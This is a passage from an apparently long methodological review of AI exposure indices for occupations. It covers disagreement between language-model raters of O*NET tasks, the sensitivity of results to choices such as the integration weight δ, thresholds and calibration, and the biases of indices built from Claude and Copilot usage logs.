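The British experiment mostly rules out erratic answers as the explanation for the differences between language models. When a model rated the same tasks twice, it put them in nearly the same order, and GPT-4o's ordering changed little when the team switched off the random sampling of words. The differences between models are stable, so they are harder to remove by averaging.

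Newer models may score higher because AI has improved and their training data include news of this, but the disagreement between models is not only a measure of progress. The Financial Times reports that GPT-5's scores were on average about twice GPT-4's, and that Yin attributes part of the rise to better AI and newer training data. Older models also scored tasks about 0.1 lower in the public-sector experiment. But Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 both came out in 2025, and their scores were at opposite ends of the range in Yin's study. In the British panel, Google's average fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 over three generations, while OpenAI's rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

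Newer models' ratings may also reflect information about which tasks people already use AI for. Henseke and colleagues checked whether ratings from later versions shifted towards the tasks that come up most in conversations with Claude. They found a significant shift in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and couldn't tell whether it came from news about AI use or from a better understanding of the work.

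Vague task statements are a more promising explanation, since each model has to fill in the missing details. The British team had another model code the short justification that came with each rating. When two raters scored the same task in the same occupational group, the one that named one more way AI could help scored it about 0.04 higher on average, and the one that named one more limitation scored it about 0.06 lower. The raters apparently filled in those details differently, although a model may also generate a justification to fit a score it has already given.

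Mouchel and colleagues built a design that could test this more directly. Their prompts can include workers' answers to six O*NET survey questions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion and how much responsibility it carries for other people's safety. A comparison version leaves the answers out. If models agree more when they have the answers, vagueness was part of the problem. But the comparison version currently also leaves out the news about AI, so any difference in agreement could come from missing facts about the job or about the technology.

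Yin argues in IZA World of Labor that raters may disagree because it is uncertain what exposure means. It might mean that AI could automate part of a task, that productivity will rise, or that jobs will disappear. Eloundou's rubric defines exposure as time saved, but raters may not stick to that definition. Claude's high scores for chief executives look more like a judgment that AI could manage people than an estimate of hours saved.

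Two other experiments support the idea that the definition matters. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models scored Chinese job advertisements on several dimensions. Reliability was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models and 0.57 for "human complementarity". The same models scored every dimension, so the differences must come mostly from how clear each concept is and how well the advertisements reveal it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used three models to score 17,951 pairs of occupation and task, with an explicit screen for physical work. Each model gave a score of zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of the pairs. Models can evidently agree on an overall level when the rubric settles the main ambiguity, though these models were newer than the ones Yin's team used.

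#### A test that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things, so one experiment could weigh them against each other. Several models and a group of experienced workers would rate the same few hundred tasks, and the researchers would make one change at a time:

| Change | Raters should move closer together if they disagree because of |
|---|---|
| Average several runs of each model | Random variation in a model's answers |
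| Add the usual minutes, tools and required quality to each task | Vague task statements |
| Give every rater the same list of what the AI can do | Different beliefs about AI's abilities |
| Ask separately whether AI could do the task and whether it would halve the time | Different readings of "exposure" |

The experiment should include experienced workers because they know the details that the models have to fill in. If the models' answers moved closer to the workers' once the models had the extra details, that would be better evidence for the vagueness explanation than if they moved closer to one another.

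Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings were right. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues that nobody can know whether current estimates are correct because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. That may be true of economy-wide effects, but time savings are easier to check. Researchers could time workers on a sample of the tasks, with and without an AI tool, and have someone judge the quality without knowing which work used the tool. Only this part of the experiment could expose a bias shared by every model.

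## Experiments that change weights, thresholds and definitions

Even if raters agreed about every task, researchers would still have to decide how much time AI must save before a task counts as exposed, how to combine an occupation's roughly 20 task ratings into one score, and how high that score must be before the occupation counts as highly exposed. Methodologists call such decisions researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices that can lead to different results.

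A team acting in good faith can still mislead readers if it tries several versions of an index and reports the one with the clearest result. If exposure had no relationship with employment, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Versions of the same index are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

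### Ten choices between O*NET and a headline

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Database release | O*NET 27.2, with 19,265 tasks, or 30.2, with 18,796 |
| Unit | Task statements, work activities or abilities |
| Time-saving threshold | AI must save 25% of the time, or 50% |
| Integration weight (δ) | Anything from 0 to 1, usually 0.5 |
| Task weights | Equal, double for core tasks, importance ratings, or estimated time shares |
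| Combining rule | An average, or a bottleneck rule in which the least exposed part sets the score |
| Merging of occupation codes | Keep O*NET's subdivisions, or average them into one SOC code |
| Crosswalk | A detailed or a coarse table for translating codes into another classification |
| Cut-off for "highly exposed" | Half of tasks, the median occupation, or the top quarter |
| Employment weights | Count every occupation once, or by its number of workers |

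Ten choices with only two options each would give 1,024 ways to get from the same database to a headline result. That number is normal for social science. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 combinations of decisions for a single earlier study.

### One invented occupation

Suppose O*NET listed an occupation called grants officer, with five tasks:

| Task | Group | Share of time | Class |
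|---|---|---|---|
| Write grant applications | Core | 20% | E1 |
| Check spending against the terms of awards | Core | 25% | E2 |
| Plan projects with local partners | Core | 40% | E0 |
| Answer questions by e-mail | Supplemental | 5% | E1 |
| File records in the grants database | Supplemental | 10% | E2 |

The occupation's score is the weight of its E1 tasks plus δ times the weight of its E2 tasks. Three ways of weighting tasks and three values of δ give nine scores:

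| Task weights | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Core tasks count double | 37.5% | 56.3% | 75% |
| By share of time | 25% | 42.5% | 60% |

Five of the nine scores are above 50%. If the country has 100,000 grants officers, a count of highly exposed workers includes either all of them or none, depending on which cell the researcher picks.

The choice of threshold or aggregation rule changes the score just as easily. If AI could save 30% of planning time by preparing agendas and writing up meetings, a 25% threshold would make planning an E1 task and raise the time-weighted score at δ = 0.5 from 42.5% to 82.5%. A bottleneck rule, which gives the occupation the score of its least exposed task, would reduce the original score to 0.

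Suppose the next release of O*NET splits planning into two task statements, one for meetings and one for site visits. With equal weights and δ = 0.5, the grants officers' score falls from 60% to exactly 50%, although their work has not changed. Eloundou's team counted occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, which would still include the grants officers, but Mouchel and colleagues count only occupations above 0.5, which would exclude them.

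Finally, the grants officers might share a SOC code with another O*NET occupation that scores 30%. Averaging that with the grants officers' 60% gives 45%, so everyone with that code drops out of the count.

### The effect of single choices on published results

Changing the time-saving threshold affects how many jobs count as exposed much more than how they rank. When Henseke and colleagues raised the threshold in their British study from 25% to 50% and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. The ranking of workers stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.91), and the link with reported AI use was about as strong.

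Importance weights matter very little. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, occupation scores with and without O*NET's importance ratings correlate at 0.9995, partly because the ratings don't vary much. A task rated 4.5 gets only one and a half times the weight of a task rated 3.0. The number of times a task is done each year varies much more, so weights based on time can change a score far more.

The usual average also assumes that each task adds to output separately. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that two occupations with the same average could be affected differently if the exposed tasks are linked steps in a process, or if one unexposed task delays the rest. The index in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) therefore uses a bottleneck rule to score tasks. Its example is a task with five activities, four that AI can do easily (scored 1) and one physical or legally critical activity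 that it can't do (scored 0). The average is 0.8, but the bottleneck score is 0. The index then uses a weighted average to combine tasks into occupations, although one task can block a job just as one step can block a task.

Which rule is better depends on the question. If the question is whether software could finish the task alone, one impossible step means it couldn't. If the question is how much time a worker would save, the other four steps still count. If all five steps take equally long and AI halves the time for four of them, the whole task takes 40% less time, which is enough for a 25% threshold but not for a 50% one.

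Merging and translating occupation codes can erase detail before anyone computes a headline figure. Mouchel and colleagues start with 923 O*NET occupations, which become 798 SOC codes, of which 750 have both wage and employment data. Crosswalks to other countries' classifications lose more. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) translates O*NET tasks into the international classification in three steps and gets 403 distinct sets of tasks for 433 occupational groups. An earlier version of the crosswalk matched only the broadest categories, which left 440 Colombian occupations sharing nine sets of tasks.

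Their index measures how much of each task an AI agent could take over, rather than exposure, but they face the same choices. They estimate that agents could take over at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time worldwide. The estimate rises to 38.6% with equal task weights, 37.7% without employment weights for detailed occupations, and 38.0% with a European list of skills in place of O*NET's tasks. The choice of scoring model changes it much more, from 35.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone to 51.4% with Claude Haiku 5.5 alone.

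Cut-offs have the largest effect when researchers use them to make a list of occupations. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* looks for "newly exposed" occupations, which score above the median for digital work but not on Felten's index. The main method finds 37, with about 8.3 million workers. The number ranges from 36 to 57 across seven ways of combining the scores, and other cut-offs raise the maximum to 69. The same 33 occupations appear under every method that combines several dimensions, so it is much safer to call these newly exposed than the rest. Another weakness of a median cut-off is that it always puts about half of occupations above the line, however much AI can do.

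Weighting occupations by employment can change the size of a relationship as well as a total. In Yu's comparison of exposure with working conditions, the coefficient for Eloundou's scores is −0.350 unweighted and −0.285 weighted by employment. For Felten's index, the coefficient is −0.528 unweighted and −0.425 weighted. The conclusion that exposed occupations have better conditions holds either way.

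### Seven models, with and without context and calibration

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on these choices, testing how much the answer to "who is exposed" depends on how researchers build the measure. Their index is compared with Eloundou's GPT-4 scores in an earlier section.

Seven language models from six developers rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET 30.2. All seven are open-weight, so other researchers can download them and repeat the ratings. The rubric keeps the four exposure classes and the 50% threshold but describes a 2026 chatbot. Each occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time shares that Bouquet and Sheffi estimated from O*NET's frequency ratings.

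The researchers then made four versions of the index by varying two things, one of which was context. With context, a model sees up to five relevant passages from about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, plus six facts about working conditions in the occupation. It also has to split the task into steps and label it by the step that takes up most of the time. Without context, it sees only the occupation, the work activities and the task.

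The other is calibration, a way of deciding how much each model's opinion counts. Without it, a task's score is the plain average of the seven ratings. With it, the researchers choose seven weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so that the weighted average comes as close as possible to a measure of how much people use Claude for the task. The four versions, and Eloundou's scores for comparison, give these results:

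| Version | Mean task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou's GPT-4 scores | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| No context, not calibrated | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| Context, not calibrated | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

The same seven models, using the same rubric and tasks, therefore count either 30 million or 69 million highly exposed workers.

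#### Why calibration lowers the scores

Calibration lowers the scores mainly because the measure of Claude usage is zero for 92% of tasks. On those tasks, a model that gives a rating of 0 fits the data better than one that gives 0.5. The procedure therefore gave 51% of the weight to Qwen3, the model with the lowest ratings, and none to two of the others.

A zero may also mean that people use a different AI product, or haven't tried AI for the task yet. The researchers therefore gave a zero less weight if the models rated the task as exposed. If the average rating was 0.8, for example, the zero got a weight of 0.2. Giving every zero full weight is also defensible, and it lowered the number of highly exposed workers from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

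#### Ranking and level

Context and calibration affect the level of the scores more than the order of the tasks. When a task that people use Claude for is paired with one that they don't, the four versions rank the used task higher 79–82% of the time, compared with 77% for Eloundou's scores. This small advantage comes partly from the new scores taking many values while Eloundou's take only three, and it disappears if the researchers round the new scores to the same three values. Among tasks that Eloundou's scores already class as exposed, the advantage is larger (64–67% compared with 54%) and remains after rounding.

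The new versions are also better at separating physical from non-physical tasks, a test that uses no data from Anthropic. They rank the non-physical task higher 87–92% of the time, against 82% for Eloundou's scores. The calibrated version with context does worst of the four and falls below Eloundou's scores after rounding, because calibration also pushes many office tasks close to zero.

No version does best on every test, and the researchers don't call any of them the correct index. They advise using the uncalibrated version with context to describe what AI can do, because calibration makes the scores reflect the habits of one company's customers. The passages, working conditions and step-by-step instructions always appear together, so the experiment can't show which part of the context matters.

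#### The integration weight

All these counts use the conventional δ of 0.5. The researchers also recalculated them for other values, keeping the ratings the same:

| δ | Eloundou's GPT-4 scores | Context, not calibrated | Context, calibrated | Rank correlation, Eloundou and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million | 0.86 |
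| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million | 0.92 |

With Eloundou's own ratings unchanged, changing δ raises the share of workers counted as highly exposed from about 4% to about 57%. The 0.5 cut-off makes the effect of δ look larger. Average exposure across workers rises by about 0.10 for each step in the table, but the number of workers above 0.5 more than triples between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5. Many occupations evidently score just below the cut-off, so a small increase moves them above it together.

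The new index is less sensitive to δ because its models put fewer tasks in the classes that need added software or image capabilities. Six of the seven models put more tasks in E1, the class for a chatbot alone, than GPT-4 did. So the calibrated index counts more exposed workers than Eloundou's scores when δ is 0 or 0.25, and fewer when δ is 0.5 or higher. A newspaper could use the same files to report that the 2023 estimate was too low or too high, depending on the δ it chose.

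#### Which occupations and workers move

At δ = 0.5, the calibrated index is lower than Eloundou's scores in 20 of the 22 major occupational groups. It is higher for legal occupations (0.60 against 0.49) and business and financial occupations (0.55 against 0.52). Market research analysts, who go from 0.50 to 0.89, are among the occupations that move most, along with the court reporters, pediatricians and paralegals discussed earlier.

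The task ratings help explain these shifts. GPT-4 classed flight attendants' announcements of delays as directly exposed, presumably because a chatbot can write an announcement. The new index classes them as unexposed, because a person still has to deliver them. It also moves lawyers' presentations to juries from E2 to E0, and judges' reading of pleadings from E2 to E1. Not every change is an improvement. Maintaining a professional license is one of the 13 tasks that went from unexposed to directly exposed, though most of the delay in that task comes from the licensing authority.

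The index also changes how exposure varies with pay. The researchers divided workers into five equal groups by the median wage of their occupation:

| Median wage | Mean exposure, Eloundou | Mean exposure, calibrated | Above 0.5, Eloundou | Above 0.5, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000–30,000 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| $30,000–38,000 | 0.309 | 0.205 | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| $38,000–49,000 | 0.332 | 0.222 | 25.2% | 21.9% |
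| $49,000–77,000 | 0.437 | 0.349 | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| $77,000–202,000 | 0.498 | 0.418 | 34.2% | 38.4% |

The best-paid group has 2.8 times the exposure of the worst-paid group under Eloundou's scores and 4.9 times under the calibrated index. But the absolute gap hardly changes (0.32 and 0.33), so whether exposure has shifted towards better-paid workers depends on whether the analyst compares ratios or differences. If a program helped everyone who scored above 0.5, switching to the calibrated index would remove almost all of its lowest-paid participants and add more of the highest-paid. Calibration accounts for more of the rise in the ratio than context does, probably because people mostly use Claude for well-paid office work.

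#### What survives and what doesn't

At every value of δ, both versions with context correlate more strongly with Claude use across occupations (0.63 to 0.70) than Eloundou's scores do (0.51 to 0.64). At δ = 0.5, though, the difference is small, and for the uncalibrated version it could be due to chance. The versions without context do no better than Eloundou's scores at δ = 0.5, so the result depends on including context.

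The count of exposed workers is not robust, and neither is the comparison with the 2023 estimate. The ranking of occupations is stable for δ of 0.25 or more, but when δ is 0, its correlation with Eloundou's ranking falls to 0.54. An agency that considers only what a chatbot can do today would therefore get noticeably different lists of occupations from the two indices.

### Why the integration weight is a normative choice

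Mouchel and colleagues call δ a normative choice because it expresses how much a speed-up should count when it depends on software that nobody has built yet. That depends on what the index is for. An agency that wants to retrain people whose work is changing this year has good reason to use a low δ, while a university planning degrees for students who will work until 2070 might reasonably use a high one. The two could agree on everything AI can do and still report very different scores. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that more evidence about AI can't settle which δ to use.

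Evidence can still help in choosing δ once the purpose is clear. Henseke and colleagues measured how strongly British workers' reported use of AI was associated with direct exposure and with exposure that needs added software or image capabilities. The ratio of the two associations estimates δ for predicting current use. It averaged 0.33 across eight of the nine rating models, ranging from −0.08 to 0.73, while the ninth gave 2.04. Six of the nine confidence intervals included the conventional 0.5, and replacing 0.5 with the estimated weights hardly improved predictions. The data on current use therefore weakly support a value below 0.5, but they don't show how much weight the university should give to future software.

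Using one δ for all tasks is also crude. Companies already sell software that drafts replies for customer service representatives, while a tool for a small occupation with unusual records may never be worth building. Data on which tools exist and what they cost could replace part of the judgment.

### Reporting, fixing and publishing the choices

One remedy is to report every defensible version, which methodologists call a multiverse analysis. Analysts often display the results as a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the high estimates use a δ of 1.

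The nine-rater experiment by Henseke and colleagues is the closest thing to a multiverse study of exposure. They test the threshold, the rubric and δ separately, and they use British survey tasks. A full specification curve for an O*NET index would cross these choices with each other and with the rest of the list. Some of them could interact. For the invented grants officers, for example, time weights put the occupation below 50% when δ is 0.5 but not when it is 1.

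The estimates in a specification curve can all be wrong in the same way. In an example from a neighboring field, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) relates employment in European countries to an index of AI hiring, which compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring. Of 200 specifications, 198 linked more AI hiring to weaker employment growth, and the estimates ranged from −1.51 to 0.10. But two or three countries account for most of the pattern, and in the data that run to 2025 it disappears without 2021, when the employment survey changed. All 200 estimates use the same index and largely the same countries, so their agreement is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

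Another remedy is to commit to the choices before seeing the results. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered their rubric, models, weights and hypotheses on October 21, 2026, before the main ratings began. The plan is embargoed until the end of January 2027. Their software won't run if anyone has altered the rubric. They had also predicted that their index would correlate with Eloundou's and Felten's at between 0.40 and 0.80, and written that a higher correlation would mean it added little to existing measures. The correlations were 0.93 and 0.89. They concede that their index doesn't offer a new ranking of occupations, though without the registration they could easily have presented those figures as proof of validity.

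They also recorded their departures from the plan. They had promised three human raters for 1,500 tasks but ended up with one pooled rating of 300 tasks, led by one of the two researchers. They excluded four countries after seeing the first results, and reported the headline figure without them (35.17%) and with them (35.20%).

Registration doesn't make a choice correct, so readers of a registered study still need to see the results of the alternatives. When the two models disagreed, the study's registered rule was to take the lower rating, which is why the headline figure is so close to the stricter model's result. Under the opposite rule, the figure would have been at least 51.4%, since any task that either model rated delegable would have counted.

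The easiest remedy is to publish the scores for each task, so that others can make their own choices. Eloundou's team released the lower and upper scores for each occupation, so anyone can recalculate them for a different δ by adding δ times the difference between them to the lower score. An occupation with scores of 20% and 80% gets 35% at δ = 0.25. Changing the task weights or the combining rule requires the task ratings, which Mouchel and colleagues publish along with each model's label and the passages it was given. They also plan to release dated updates, so that users can compare two versions task by task.

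Even task-level files are limited if they contain only classes. An E0 label could mean that AI would save 45% of the time or none, so researchers can't use it to apply a 25% threshold. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño asked their models to estimate the percentage of each task's time that an agent could take over, as well as the task's level. These percentages average 29.5% worldwide, and other researchers can apply any threshold to them.

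## Records of AI use matched to O*NET tasks

Since February 2025, AI companies have published counts of real conversations sorted into O*NET's categories, so exposure researchers can also study what people use AI for. These counts depend on O*NET's wording, the language model that does the sorting, and who uses the product, but not on a rater's guess about how much time AI saves.

### From a Claude conversation to a task statement

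The best-known series is the Anthropic Economic Index. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, describe the method behind its first release, which covered one million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans in a week of December 2024:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and says whether it might involve an occupational task. If not, the conversation drops out.
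2. O*NET's 19,530 distinct task statements are too many for one prompt, so Claude has arranged them in advance as a tree with 12 branches at the top and 474 in the middle. For each conversation, it picks the best branch at each level until it reaches a single statement.
3. The program counts the conversations for each task. For privacy, it discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.
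4. If several occupations share a statement, they split its count equally. Kindergarten and elementary teachers therefore get the same credit for a shared task, although far more people teach elementary school.

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and 4% had it in at least three quarters.

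The matched occupation isn't necessarily the user's. A conversation about planning one's own meals counts towards dietitians, and a request for a basic omelette recipe can count towards cooks. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed the first step were not for work.

They also checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the chosen task acceptable in 86% of them. This is a lenient test because several task statements often fit the same conversation. They then classified groups of similar conversations instead of single ones, using a larger sample from slightly different weeks. The two methods ranked broad occupational groups almost identically (a rank correlation of at least 0.95), but the correlation was as low as 0.58 for occupations and 0.22 for tasks. This is partly because O*NET lists near-duplicates, such as one task about troubleshooting network problems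 and another about initial debugging. The counts are therefore much more reliable for broad groups than for single tasks. For single tasks, surveys of workers also suggest that chat classifiers favor generic statements.

The September 2025 edition of the series added traffic from the API, the connection through which companies build Claude into their own software, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2025). The June 2026 edition gives monthly figures and separates the API from Claude's own apps (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic between November 2025 and February 2026.

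### From a Copilot conversation to work activities

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used O*NET's intermediate work activities to classify about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They chose these activities over O*NET's task statements because they wanted to know where AI could be useful regardless of who was using it.

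For each conversation, GPT-4o writes one line on what the user wanted and one on what the AI did, each in the style of an O*NET activity, and rewords each line four times. A program ranks the 332 activities by how close their wording is to these lines. GPT-4o then goes down the ranking, 20 activities at a time, and decides whether each one fits. On average, a conversation matched three activities for what the user wanted and six for what the AI did.

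In 40% of conversations, the user and the chatbot had no activity in common. For example, someone who asks how to replace a tap is doing a repair, while the chatbot is explaining technical details. Anthropic's classifier records only the task the chatbot performed, so the repair would probably not appear in Anthropic's index.

Each occupation then gets an applicability score:

score = Σ (covered × completion × scope × weight), summed over the occupation's activities

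*Covered* is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of activity in the logs, and 0 otherwise. *Completion* is the share of the activity's conversations in which, according to a language model, Copilot finished the work. *Scope* is the share in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. *Weight* is the activity's importance in the occupation. An activity with a weight of 0.6, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.24 to the score if it is covered, and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculate one score for users' goals and one for Copilot's actions, then average them.

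The 0.05% threshold limits the influence of the most popular activities, since a very common activity counts no more toward coverage than one just over the threshold. But Tomlinson and colleagues chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered. They warn that the absolute scores depend strongly on this choice and that comparisons between occupations are more meaningful.

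The matching is only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.51 between two people labeling the same conversations and 0.40 between people and the model. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to unclear boundaries between the activities, so a better model might not help much. Even so, the scores correlate at only 0.13 with wages but at 0.73 with the scores from Eloundou's annotators, which is good evidence that people use AI roughly where raters expected.

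Broad activities also produce some odd results. Bellhops and concierges score higher (0.30) than engineers (0.22), presumably because answering customers' questions is both a large part of a concierge's job and a common use of chatbots.

### Observed exposure and its gate

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Claude records with Eloundou's scores in a measure they call observed exposure. As Mouchel and colleagues write it out, the score for each task is

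r = [work use ≥ 100] × [β ≥ 0.5] × α

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first requires at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic in the sample. The second requires that GPT-4, using Eloundou's rubric, gave the task a β of 0.5 or 1. The automation factor α ranges from 0.5, if people only use Claude to help them do the task, to 1, if they hand it over completely. An occupation's score is the average of r over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the time each one takes.

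Suppose three tasks take 50%, 30% and 20% of a worker's time. The first has 5,000 observations, a β of 1 and an α of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The second has only 90 observations, so it scores 0. The third has 2,000 observations but a β of 0, so it also scores 0. Observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, although people use Claude for all three tasks.

The measure gives much lower figures than the scores it starts from. Computer and mathematical occupations have 33% observed exposure, against 94% for β alone. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory tried alternatives to many of their choices and found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed. But all those versions used the same company's logs, so the test does not show how the ranking would change with another company's users.

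#### Why the gate spoils the check

Researchers would like to test exposure scores against records of AI use, but the scoring rule guarantees part of the agreement between them. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 classed as unexposed can never get a positive score from use alone.

A random rating shows how large the effect can be. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, a rater picks 500 at random and marks them as exposed. People use Claude for 100 of the 1,000 tasks, with no relation to the rating. About 50 of those 100 will be marked unexposed, and the gate sets these to zero. That leaves 50 positive tasks, all marked exposed, and 950 zeros, of which 450 are marked exposed and 500 unexposed. If a positive task is paired with a zero at random, the positive task has the higher rating in 53% of pairs and the two tie in 47%. Counting ties as half, the random rating scores 76%.

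Eloundou's scores got 77% in the same test by Mouchel and colleagues, which is therefore barely better than a worthless rating would get. Among tasks that all passed the gate, where the gate can't affect the comparison, the scores got only 54%.

Eloundou's scores agree better with the raw logs, which have no gate. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of Claude use falls on tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1, which make up a little over half of all tasks. This supports the division between exposed and unexposed tasks, though coding accounts for about a third of Claude.ai conversations, so a few popular tasks strongly influence the figure.

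### Platform users and the workforce

Even a perfect classifier would describe only the people who use the product. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut compare the Claude conversations of February 2026 with US employment:

| Occupational group | Share of employment | Share of consumer Claude conversations | Share of enterprise (API) traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
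| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Some researchers argue that any exposure score made from logs of AI conversations mixes what AI can do in an occupation with how many of the platform's conversations come from that occupation. Microsoft's users resemble the workforce more closely than Anthropic's do, but no platform measure has a rank correlation with employment above 0.33.

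#### The error in symbols

Yin and Ogut write the score that platform p gives to occupation o as

score = ψ × E + η + u

E is true exposure. ψ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. It is about 32.3 / 3.4 = 9.5 for computer and mathematical work and 0.7 / 8.8 = 0.08 for food preparation. If both groups had a true exposure of 0.5, their scores would be about 4.75 and 0.04. η covers selection within an occupation, for example if accountants take tax questions to Claude but do bookkeeping in other software. u is random noise.

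If a researcher uses this score to estimate the effect of exposure on employment, the estimate follows the same formula as for errors by language-model raters, βλκ / (λ²κ + 1), where β is the true effect, λ is how steeply the platform's scores rise with true exposure, and κ is the ratio of the variance of true exposure to that of the noise. Both λ and κ differ between platforms, so the estimate depends on which platform the data come from. Collecting more conversations makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias, because they come from the same kind of users.

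The formula explains less of Yin and Ogut's results than it seems to, because they first convert every score to standard deviations. The estimate then becomes β × SD(E) × r, where r is the correlation between the score and true exposure. A badly skewed user base can shrink that estimate, but it can reverse the sign only if the platform's scores are negatively correlated with true exposure.

#### Ten versions of one regression

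To see how much the platform matters in practice, Yin and Ogut ran one regression with ten sets of scores. The outcome was employment in the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, from 2015 to 2024. The regression compared the change after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. The figures below are percentage points of employment for each standard deviation of exposure:

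| Source of the scores | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Claude, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Consumer Claude, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Enterprise Claude, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| Enterprise Claude, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, February 2026 use | −0.155 | −0.001 |
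| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 | −0.036 |

Yin and Ogut report that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9, the ratio of −0.222 to −0.116. This leaves out the two reweighted versions, and with them the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest. Two researchers using consumer Claude data, one from the first release and one from the latest, would have reported effects of −0.12 and −0.22.

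The pandemic accounts for much of the apparent effect. In-person workers lost far more jobs than office workers in 2020, as Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment data also show. When in-person employment recovered, exposed occupations appeared to lose ground. If 2020 and 2021 are excluded, the effect of observed exposure disappears, but the estimates from Copilot and the latest consumer Claude data remain. Six sets of scores also fail a test of whether exposed and unexposed occupations were on similar paths before 2022. When Yin and Ogut allow for shared shocks within each of the 22 major occupational groups, none of the estimates they tested is statistically significant. The regression shows that the choice of platform matters, but it is poor evidence that AI reduced employment.

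#### Consumer and enterprise channels

Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure for three releases, once with a company's consumer conversations and once with its enterprise API traffic. The consumer version gave −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076, and the enterprise version gave +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055. Both versions used the same classifier and task ratings, so Yin and Ogut attribute the change of sign to the user base.

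That reading is too strong, because none of the positive estimates is statistically significant and the simple enterprise shares in the table above give clearly negative ones. The samples also differ. The February 2026 regressions cover 5.8 million person-years for the consumer version and 4.5 million for the enterprise version. User composition could still be responsible, but not through the error formula, because a channel with more than half its traffic in computing surely doesn't rank occupations in the opposite order to their true exposure. It more likely matters because the two channels emphasize occupations whose employment changed for other reasons, such as a slump in technology hiring.

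#### Reweighting to the workforce

Because ψ is observable, Yin and Ogut propose dividing each score by it. The result is E + η/ψ + u/ψ, so the division removes selection between occupations but not within them. This correction shrinks the estimate for Copilot by 42% and the estimate for observed exposure by 93%. Occupations with higher observed exposure also tend to have weaker official growth projections, which Massenkoff and McCrory had offered as some validation of their measure. The correction weakens this relationship too. One standard deviation more exposure goes with 0.70 points less projected growth over ten years before the correction, and 0.38 points less after it.

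If selection within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between them, the true effect lies between the raw and reweighted figures. Nobody can check this condition yet, because doing so would require data on how a representative sample of workers divides its time among O*NET tasks.

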